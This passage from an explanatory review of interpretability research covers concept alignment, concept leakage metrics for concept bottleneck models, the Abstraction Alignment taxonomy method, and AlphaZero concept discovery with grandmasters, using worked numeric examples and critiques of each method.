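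Some concepts only make sense together. A defect's position takes two numbers to describe, and a model may use a distance and an angle where the inspector uses horizontal and vertical coordinates. The definition then matches a group of variables to a group of concepts, provided the person can follow the conversion. The paper leaves this condition informal, and whether it holds depends on what the person knows.

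Concepts can also affect one another, as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour. In an aligned model, heating the metal changes the colour variable too. But if someone directly changes the temperature variable inside the model, the colour variable may not change. An overseer who wants to edit a model's variables therefore needs a further guarantee that those variables affect one another in the same way as the overseer's own concepts do.

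A model's features are easier to name when each one corresponds to a single human concept. With ten yes-or-no concepts, changing the features about ten times is then enough to match them. If the model contains the same information in scrambled form, matching it to the concepts may take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, examples.

The definition assumes that the overseer's vocabulary consists of variables that someone can adjust and observe. The paper reports no experiment with people, and it notes that existing metrics don't cover concepts that affect one another.

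*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition with no parameters to tune: a concept is a set of descriptions together with all the objects that fit them. A translation preserves the concept if the translated description fits the same objects, as "noir" does for "black". The result depends on which objects we consider. In a batch of parts where every crack shows a dark line and nothing else does, "cracked" and "dark line" fit the same parts and count as one concept. The definition also takes the user's mental models as given.

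### When a variable carries more than its name

*Concept leakage* occurs when a variable named for one concept carries information about others. Suppose half the parts are cracked and half are rusty, independently of each other, and a model has the following variable, which its developers have named "cracked".

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Sound, clean | 0 |
| Sound, rusty | 0.2 |
| Cracked, clean | 1 |
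| Cracked, rusty | 1.2 |

A probe that predicts "cracked" whenever the value is above 0.6 is always right. But the value also determines whether the part is rusty, so it carries 1 bit about each concept. A linear probe would detect only some of this leaked information about rust, because a single threshold classifies at most 75% of parts correctly. A small neural network could predict rust perfectly, so the amount of usable information depends on the class of probes. Rounding the value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak.

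To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues pick a label that depends only on concepts the variables should ignore. In their example, a model has variables for the shape and size of a white figure, and the label indicates which corner of the image the figure is nearer to. Leakage is how much better the best possible predictor does at predicting the label with the variables than without them, measured in average log probability. They change the ignored concepts by intervention so that ordinary correlations don't count. The variable in the table has a leakage of 1 bit when the label is "rusty".

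They prove that aligned variables have no leakage. They also argue that zero leakage shows the variables contain nothing about the ignored concepts, but this doesn't follow. A variable can carry less information about the label than about the concepts that determine the label, though never more. For example, a "cracked" variable that also encodes a part's colour will show no leakage on a label that depends only on the part's position, so an overseer would have to test many labels.

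### Measuring leakage in trained models

Leakage matters most for *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of named concepts and then compute their decision from those predictions alone. This design is meant to let an overseer correct a wrongly predicted concept and see the decision change accordingly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may encode that information in its variable for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would then erase the information about spread.

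Their *concepts-task leakage* score compares how much the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c each reveal about the decision y:

CTL = [I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose the factory scraps every part that is cracked or rusty. Whether a part is cracked carries 0.311 bits about this decision. The variable in the table determines the decision, so it carries all 0.811 bits, and its score is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62. A second score, *interconcept leakage*, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts. If the model also has a clean yes-or-no variable for rust, the score for the pair is 0.71, although cracks and rust are independent.

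*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as I(y;ĉ|c), the information the predicted concepts add about the decision once the true concepts are known. In the example, leakage is 0.5 bits if "cracked" is the only listed concept. If "rusty" is also listed, leakage falls to zero because the two true concepts together determine the decision. The CTL score of the "cracked" variable is still 0.62, so CTL is the better check on whether each variable encodes only the concept it is named after.

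High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of objects in a room, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a last stage trained on the true concepts from the start, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model had received less pressure to learn the concepts, and it scored higher on both measures of leakage.

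Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest for photographs of skin lesions. The older Oracle Impurity Score, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's variable, had a lower correlation on all eight. The older score was also well above zero even for models that can't leak because they round every concept to yes or no. Interconcept leakage did slightly worse than the older score on three of the eight datasets, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores beat it on all of them.

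The shortfall is an imperfect standard because it can be zero even when there is a leak. In the factory example, a last stage that has learned to scrap parts with a value above 0.1 makes no mistakes. If we replace the values with the true verdicts, its accuracy falls to 75%. But a last stage trained on the true verdicts would also reach 75%, so the shortfall is zero.

A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the scores for four kinds of concept-based model, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.108 for the leakiest kind, 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for the least leaky kind. The least leaky kind scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so even if its concepts are clean, they don't explain its decisions.

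All these scores need the true value of every listed concept, which in practice comes from annotators' labels. If annotators labeled every dark line a crack, a model that copied their labels exactly would be scored as having no leakage.

### Comparing a model's confusions with a taxonomy

Labels treat every concept separately, but people know that a hairline crack and an open crack are both cracks. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's mistakes are consistent with such relationships, on the assumption that a model confuses things it represents as similar. The method assigns the model's output probabilities to the most specific categories in a human taxonomy, then adds them up to get the probability of each broader category.

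Suppose a factory's taxonomy groups hairline and open cracks under "crack", and scratches and pen strokes under "surface mark". Two models are unsure about the same hairline crack.

| | Hairline crack | Open crack | Scratch | Crack | Surface mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

*Abstraction match* is the average drop in entropy when we move up a level. Models A and B both start with 1.36 bits of entropy. Moving up removes 66% of it for model A but only 29% for model B, although they would have the same accuracy score.

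Boggust and colleagues define two other measures. *Concept co-confusion* finds pairs of categories between which the model often divides its probability. It is the entropy of the two probabilities divided by the entropy of an even split, averaged over inputs. *Subgraph preference* measures how often the highest probability in one part of the taxonomy exceeds the highest in another.

The first case study used a small image classifier with 67.7% accuracy that sorts photographs into 100 categories, arranged in 20 groups of five. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier settled on one category or one group, but these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes, so most mistakes crossed the boundaries of the human groups. The group "people" was an exception, since combining babies, boys, girls, men and women into that group resolved 74% of the uncertainty about them.

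A poor match can also result from flaws in the taxonomy. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins, but the taxonomy puts sharks in a separate group because of biological differences that a tiny photograph doesn't show. The taxonomy also splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups so that every group has five members.

To study language models, Boggust and colleagues used WordNet, a large database of English words and how they relate. Five models from 2018 and 2019 filled in missing words, such as a person's profession. An existing benchmark compares one specific answer with one general one, such as "painter" with "artist". Using all of WordNet's taxonomy extends the comparison to more than 1,500 concepts at nine levels. For places, the larger version of BERT rated the specific answer as more likely 42% of the time on the existing benchmark, and rated any specific answer as more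 likely 97% of the time on the WordNet test. Some of the increase may arise because the measure takes the highest probability in each group of words, which favors groups with more words.

Three language-model researchers tried the method. One found that a model often confused lawyers with painters, which suggested that the confusion came from an accident in the training text. Another saw that the method could be useful when a model's probability was spread over several wrong but related professions. The model could then give the correct answer, "artist", instead of its most probable guess, "magician".

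The medical study examined a dataset instead of a model. Four experts compared the diagnosis codes on 3,372 hospital records with the official hierarchy of more than 21,000 codes. They found that staff often used vague "other and unspecified" codes, and they worried that a model trained on the records would learn to do the same. The hierarchy was part of the cause, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in its next edition.

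These were exploratory studies with seven experts in total, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with alternatives. The method reveals little when a model is confident, because there is no confusion to analyse. It treats the taxonomy as the human vocabulary, and membership in a category is all or nothing, so a wolf and a schnauzer count equally as dogs.

### Concepts that the overseer lacks

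A model may also have useful concepts that people have no name for. The clearest test comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players don't have.

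Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in one layer of AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, they took the line of play it chose and several worse lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector v whose dot product with the activations is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones at every step. Among the vectors that qualified, they picked the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 1) on a rejected one, the vector (1, 0) separates them with scores of 3 and 1.

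The search for advanced ideas used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on the rest. Students trained on these positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

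The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates. AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than human games in the layer they mainly studied (8,269 compared with 7,857), even though its positions were no more varied as inputs.

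This test defines the human vocabulary by how AlphaZero's network represents recorded human games. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could therefore count as new. A positive score means only that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, so human games may still contain it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

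| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47% correct, where a "correct" move is the one AlphaZero chose. In one puzzle, a grandmaster had placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

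The results are encouraging but statistically weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The human study also had no comparison group that learned from random positions, as the test with student programs did. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players at this level.

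It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, as improving one's pieces by exploiting tactical weaknesses, and concede that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. As in the odd-one-out task, a grandmaster may make the same choice as AlphaZero for a different reason.
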